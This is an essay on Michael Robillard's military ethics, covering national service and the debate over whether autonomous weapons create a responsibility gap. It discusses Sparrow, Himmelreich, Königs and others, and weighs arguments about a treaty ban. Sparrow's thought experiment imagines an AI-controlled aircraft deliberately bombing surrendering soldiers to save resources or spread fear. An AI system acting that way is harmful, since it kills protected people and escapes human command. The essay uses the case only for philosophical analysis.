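In the last full chapter of *Outsourcing Duty*, Robillard and Strawser consider reforming recruitment and pay, returning to the citizen-soldier, and giving veterans a greater official say in decisions about war and foreign policy. The Chronicles reviewer thought they avoided taking a position on national service, but according to the abstract on PhilPeople, the chapter argues for the citizen-soldier model. Robillard also told the Whitman audience that he was "most sympathetic" to giving the public a greater personal stake in war, possibly through a draft. He added that national service could also be civilian, such as fighting fires in Wyoming or building roads.

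More honest recruiting would help the 18-year-old directly. Higher pay is a weaker remedy on Robillard and Strawser's own terms. Parry and Easton cite them for the worry that money and moral risk can't be measured on the same scale. If that is right, no bonus can make up for the moral risk a soldier faces at the checkpoint. Giving veterans a greater say would add to the responsibilities of people who supposedly have too many already, although it would give them some power over the decisions they have to carry out.

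Robillard argues for mandatory service on grounds of fairness and legitimacy in "Skin in the Game", which PhilPeople lists in the 2023 volume of the *Journal of Military Ethics*. The historian Andrew Bacevich and the retired general Stanley McChrystal had already called for citizen-soldiers or a draft. People usually defend such proposals on prudential grounds instead, for example by saying that politicians would start fewer wars if more families had someone in uniform.

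His argument from fairness is that, at least since 9/11, a shrinking part of American society has done most of the fighting and ended up with most of the "dirty hands", philosophers' term for the moral stain that may remain on someone who does a terrible thing for good reasons. His argument from legitimacy starts from the requirement that a just war have a legitimate authority, which in a democracy depends on the will of the people. He thinks that leaving war to so few citizens weakens the legitimacy of continued American warfighting. He thinks both arguments support some form of mandatory national service.

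The appeal to the will of the people is harder to defend if the people don't want to serve. According to the Chronicles reviewer, slightly less than half of Americans support even one year of mandatory service, and nearly 60% of those under 30 oppose it. Robillard could say that people still have a duty even if they would rather not perform it, but that reply relies on fairness and wouldn't strengthen the argument from legitimacy.

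National service would also leave the killing to a few people. The veterans in the Chronicles review expected some conscripts to paint buildings at home while others risked their lives abroad. Robillard's remarks in Whitman suggest a partial answer, that service of any kind would give people "some damn sense that we're shared citizens". It might, but he objected to the unequal distribution of dirty hands, which a year of fighting fires would not change.

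A draft lottery fits his argument better, since everyone of the right age would at least share the chance of ending up at the checkpoint. That chance might be small. In an older study for the Congressional Budget Office, Fernandez found that the military would need only a small draft, if any, unless it grew greatly, and that conscription wouldn't change its social makeup much. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, making service an obligation could also deepen the divide between those who serve and those who don't or can't.

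A draft could spread the moral burden more fairly across society, but it would be harder on some of the people it selected. Parry and Easton list coercion as one way of imposing moral risk, and a drafted teenager who believes the war is unjust is worse off than a volunteer who at least chose to join the Army.

Conscripts might also do the job less well, and Fernandez expected a draft to reduce the quality of recruits somewhat. If professionals would kill fewer innocent people, that is a strong reason to leave the fighting to them. Robillard considers a related problem in "Fighting for One's Self", his chapter in *Who Should Die?*, where an outsider could defend a victim more effectively, and with less harm, than the victim could defend himself. Drawing on work by the philosophers Daniel Statman and Helen Frowe on the defense of one's honor, Robillard argues that the outsider still has good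 reason, within limits, to let the victim fight or even encourage him to. But that victim is resisting an attack on himself. An American conscript in a distant war usually isn't, and the civilians at his checkpoint have a strong interest in facing the most competent soldier available.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, includes a note on Robillard and Strawser's article. The note raises the more radical possibility that armies could end the exploitation of soldiers by replacing them with autonomous weapons.

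## Why does he say there are no killer robots?

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle, because he thinks moral responsibility would remain even if machines did the fighting. He sees only two possibilities. If a weapon were a moral agent, it would bear the soldier's responsibility itself, and sending it to war might wrong it. Otherwise, the responsibility would stay with the people who built and deployed it.

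A 2012 Pentagon directive, which Robillard quotes in *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (The New York Times, 2018), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Taken literally, this definition covers some old weapons, such as land mines, which "select" whoever steps on them, and Israel's Harpy missile, which searches for an enemy radar and dives on it. Campaigners worry about more sophisticated weapons that hunt people. According to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, more than a dozen countries are developing highly capable autonomous weapons, and fighters in some current conflicts already use such weapons.

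Some philosophers object to these weapons because they think the weapons would create a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes wrongful harm and nobody can justly be held responsible.

### Sparrow's bombed column

Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument of this kind in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, not because of a malfunction. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that a massacre would frighten the soldiers watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial.

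Sparrow rules out blaming the programmers, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer is a more natural candidate, since we hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. But if the machine, unlike a shell, really picks its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the officer for its choices.

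That leaves the machine, which he doesn't think we could punish. We could dock its wages or destroy it, but that would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could make us sympathize. A machine like that would be a moral person, and we ought to care about its death as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it instead of a soldier.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unjust, because we owe it to our enemies that somebody can answer for their deaths. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to a weapon that would typically leave nobody to blame. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but not mature enough to be responsible for themselves.

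### Acting for the right reasons

Robillard's other opponents include two of his collaborators, Jenkins and Strawser, who edited *Who Should Die?* with him. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which they wrote earlier with Duncan Purves, raises two further objections to autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can write moral reasoning down as a set of rules. Good judgment involves noticing which details matter in a particular case, and a machine that only applied rules would lack it.

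Their other objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Many people would be uneasy about sending a sociopath to war, even if he killed only legitimate targets, because moral reasons mean nothing to him. They would also be uneasy about sending a racist who enlisted for the chance to kill people he hates, even if he kept to the rules. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, because it can't act for the right reasons. They don't treat this as decisive, and allow that a machine might still be the better choice if it made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

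They also did not accept that armies should use machines to spare soldiers from moral exploitation, a subject Strawser and Robillard were already working on together. They thought society should instead take more care to recruit soldiers who can handle the moral decisions that war requires.

### Agent or institution

Robillard thinks all these critics imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them, which he considers incoherent. He gives a short version of his reply in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's blog. He breaks the argument for a responsibility gap into four steps. To fight ethically, we must be able to hold someone responsible for the harm that war causes. We can't justly blame the people who program and use an autonomous weapon. We can't blame the weapon either. Therefore, it is wrong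 to fight with such a weapon.

He asks whether the weapon is a moral agent, meaning something that can guide itself by moral and factual reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. If it is, it is responsible in proportion to its autonomy, like anyone else involved. That leaves no gap in responsibility, but turning the machine off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could be seriously wrong.

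If an autonomous weapon isn't a moral agent, people are responsible for the harm it does. Each person is responsible to the extent that he knew or should have known what harm he was contributing to, and could have acted differently. Robillard makes an exception for true accidents that no rational person could have foreseen. Nobody is to blame for those, just as nobody is to blame when any other military equipment fails unforeseeably.

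This also gives him a reply to the objection about reasons. A machine that isn't an agent doesn't act for bad reasons any more than a land mine does, so we should examine the reasons of the people who deploy it. Purves and colleagues could answer that they object precisely because nobody is considering, at the moment of the killing, whether this particular person ought to die.

Robillard describes a weapon that isn't an agent as a social institution in physical form. In his article for The New York Times, he imagines people carrying out by hand the exact procedure in the weapon's software. One clerk might read the sensor data, another might compare it with a list of permitted targets, and a third might pass on the order to fire. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of workers carries out the procedure. Dividing the blame among the people behind the weapon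 may be hard, but it was also hard after the Challenger disaster and the BP oil spill.

The comparison leaves out that every clerk is a moral agent who might notice the white flag and refuse to pass on the order. An army that replaces the clerks with software removes people who could have stopped the strike, and whom we could have blamed for failing to stop it. That is a reason to prefer the office, even if the office and the computer would usually pick the same targets.

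### The column again

If the aircraft that bombed the surrendering soldiers is a moral agent, it has committed a war crime and we should put it on trial, as we would a pilot. Its commander, like any officer whose subordinate disobeys, would be to blame only if he gave a bad order or supervised badly. We would also have to ask whether the aircraft had ever agreed to fight.

Now suppose it isn't a moral agent. Perhaps an engineer instructed the software to minimize costs and forgot to rule out killing prisoners. Perhaps the testers never simulated a surrender, and the commander sent the aircraft to a sector where he knew the enemy was about to give up. On Robillard's view, they are all responsible, to different degrees. If everyone had taken proper care and an unforeseeable fault had caused the bombing, it would have been an accident.

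Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft acted deliberately and with full knowledge of the situation. Robillard's natural response is that Sparrow has described a moral agent and then refused to hold it responsible.

### Agents that aren't responsible

But a ten-year-old also acts deliberately, and we don't hold him fully responsible. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) calls things that can form beliefs, decide and act but can't be responsible for what they do "merely minimal agents", and he assumes that autonomous weapons are among them.

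Robillard can say that a minimal agent isn't a moral agent in his sense, because his definition includes the capacity to bear responsibility. But it doesn't follow that other people are responsible for everything a minimal agent does. Simpson and Müller (2016) give a possible counterexample in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death.

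The middle ground that Sparrow describes is therefore coherent. But Simpson and Müller deny that it absolves anyone who arms a child or a robot of responsibility. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, and Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Similarly, someone who hands a learner driver the keys and lets him drive alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. This gives Robillard most of what he wants without requiring every machine to be either a full moral agent or a mere instrument.

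Himmelreich answers Sparrow by examining what a commander controls. He says an officer controls an outcome if some order the officer could give would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and it would occur in none of them without that order. An officer who tells a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether people there face the risk of being bombed. He doesn't control whether it bombs a particular column, because in slightly different conditions it might have bombed something else, or nothing. Himmelreich compares him to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is responsible even though he doesn't control which victim dies.

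Unlike the killer, who wants someone to die, the officer presumably doesn't want to kill prisoners. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a risky attempt to save a climber, in which the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision, even if he isn't to blame for it. If the officer is answerable only in this way, Sparrow can still object that there is no one to punish for bombing the column.

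### Where blame runs out

Suppose forty engineers each made a small, defensible choice, and together these led to the bombing of the column. Each engineer might deserve a little blame, but not enough for a war crimes conviction. Robillard accepts that what the weapon does may not match anyone's intentions, but says this can happen in any collective enterprise. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also sets aside this "problem of many hands" because it isn't specific to autonomous systems.

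That is a fair answer to Sparrow, who thinks the machine's autonomy creates the gap. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to buy the weapons, which needs to know whether they will make an old problem worse. A commenter on Robillard's post similarly said that he may have removed a metaphysical gap but left a practical one.

Robillard's exception for accidents is also too narrow. Engineers often know that a system will occasionally fail, even if they can't predict when. Simpson and Müller consider a bridge that collapses after a once-in-300-years rainfall. Such rain is foreseeable, so the collapse isn't an accident in Robillard's sense, but nobody did wrong if a stronger bridge would have wasted resources. They think some failures of autonomous weapons could be blameless in the same way if the weapons are reliable enough and distribute risk fairly, and they want governments to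 regulate this. We can't use Robillard's distinction between culpable harms and unforeseeable accidents to decide whether one bombed column in ten thousand missions would be acceptable.

Königs agrees with Robillard that a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse carelessness or malice. If an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders, she is to blame even though she couldn't control it at the time. Believers in responsibility gaps therefore need a case in which everyone took proper care and the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. Unlike Robillard, Königs is willing to accept that such cases may exist, but he doubts they would matter much. An army can spare civilians and keep harm proportionate whether or not anyone is responsible for a given death. If the worry is about respect for the enemy, the army could put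 up a monument or hold a minute's silence.

Sparrow thinks the dead soldiers' families are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and the monument is a poor substitute for that. Königs makes a better point when he says that the most powerful way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that accepting that there is a responsibility gap and being indifferent to it makes no sense. This is mostly a dispute about the word "gap", because Königs could speak of an absence of responsibility instead and we would still have to decide how bad it was.

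Sparrow had conceded part of Robillard's point by 2016. In his paper *Robots and Respect*, he accepted that the strongest argument from respect works only if the robot itself does the killing. If commanders use the robot to kill, the argument depends on conventions about what respect requires. He still thought an argument based on those conventions was enough to justify a prohibition.

More recent work often sides with Robillard, though not always for his reasons. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept defective and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

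Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, comes closest to Robillard's view that autonomous weapons aren't agents. Wood (2024) argued that one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon. Wood (2026) adds that current autonomous systems, and those likely in the near future, don't really make decisions. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, which is bad for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The owner can't change the setting during the meeting, but he is the one who forgot about his colleague.

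In the same way, Wood thinks soldiers who limit a weapon's targets and use beforehand can control it even if they cannot recall it. But he assumes that armies and manufacturers act in good faith, so he says less about Robillard's worry that people might treat a weapon's autonomy as an excuse not to examine their own part in what it does.

### Would a ban help?

Governments could accept Robillard's whole argument and still ban autonomous weapons, because a weapon may be too dangerous to allow even when people are fully responsible for using it. He says in The New York Times that he worries deeply about the dangers of autonomous weapons, and his doubts about a ban are mostly practical.

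In *Why banning autonomous killer robots wouldn't solve anything*, a 2017 essay in the magazine Aeon, he and Burri point out that someone could turn a self-driving car into a weapon by teaching it to run over pedestrians instead of swerving. Such crude weapons would remain a threat even if every army obeyed a ban, and armies might need more sophisticated ones to counter them. They also suggest that other countries might have intervened in the Rwandan genocide if doing so had cost them only money. In the New York Times, Robillard adds that it would be hard to say exactly what a treaty should ban. He asks whether we would also ban an army of people who carried out the same procedure as the software.

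A treaty needn't do so, because it could prohibit the computerized version for having no clerks who can refuse. The reprogrammed car shows that a ban would be incomplete, but states prohibit the use of chlorine as a weapon even though it has ordinary industrial uses. Simpson and Müller, who defend killer robots, cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel land mines as evidence that countries can agree to give up a weapon, though they think this is easier before anyone relies on it.

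The Rwanda example is weaker. A machine sent to stop the genocide would have had to distinguish killers carrying machetes from farmers carrying them. And if machines made intervention cost only money, they would do the same for aggression. Robillard himself objects that most Americans have too little personal stake in their wars, and a war fought by machines would give them even less.

Human Rights Watch (2016) wants to ban weapons that operate without "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and by its count 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban in July 2018. Robillard dislikes this language because it suggests that human control could disappear, and with it human responsibility. But an officer who launches a weapon he can't recall gives up control over what it attacks but is still responsible for launching it. Campaigners can therefore agree with Robillard about responsibility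 and still demand more control. Some share his dislike of the phrase "killer robots", which Issues in Science and Technology calls misleading.

States have discussed a treaty at the United Nations since 2014. Wood (2026) reports that the UN's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some governments found "meaningful human control" too political. The new wording doesn't settle whether a person must approve each attack or whether, as Wood argues, limits set in advance are enough.
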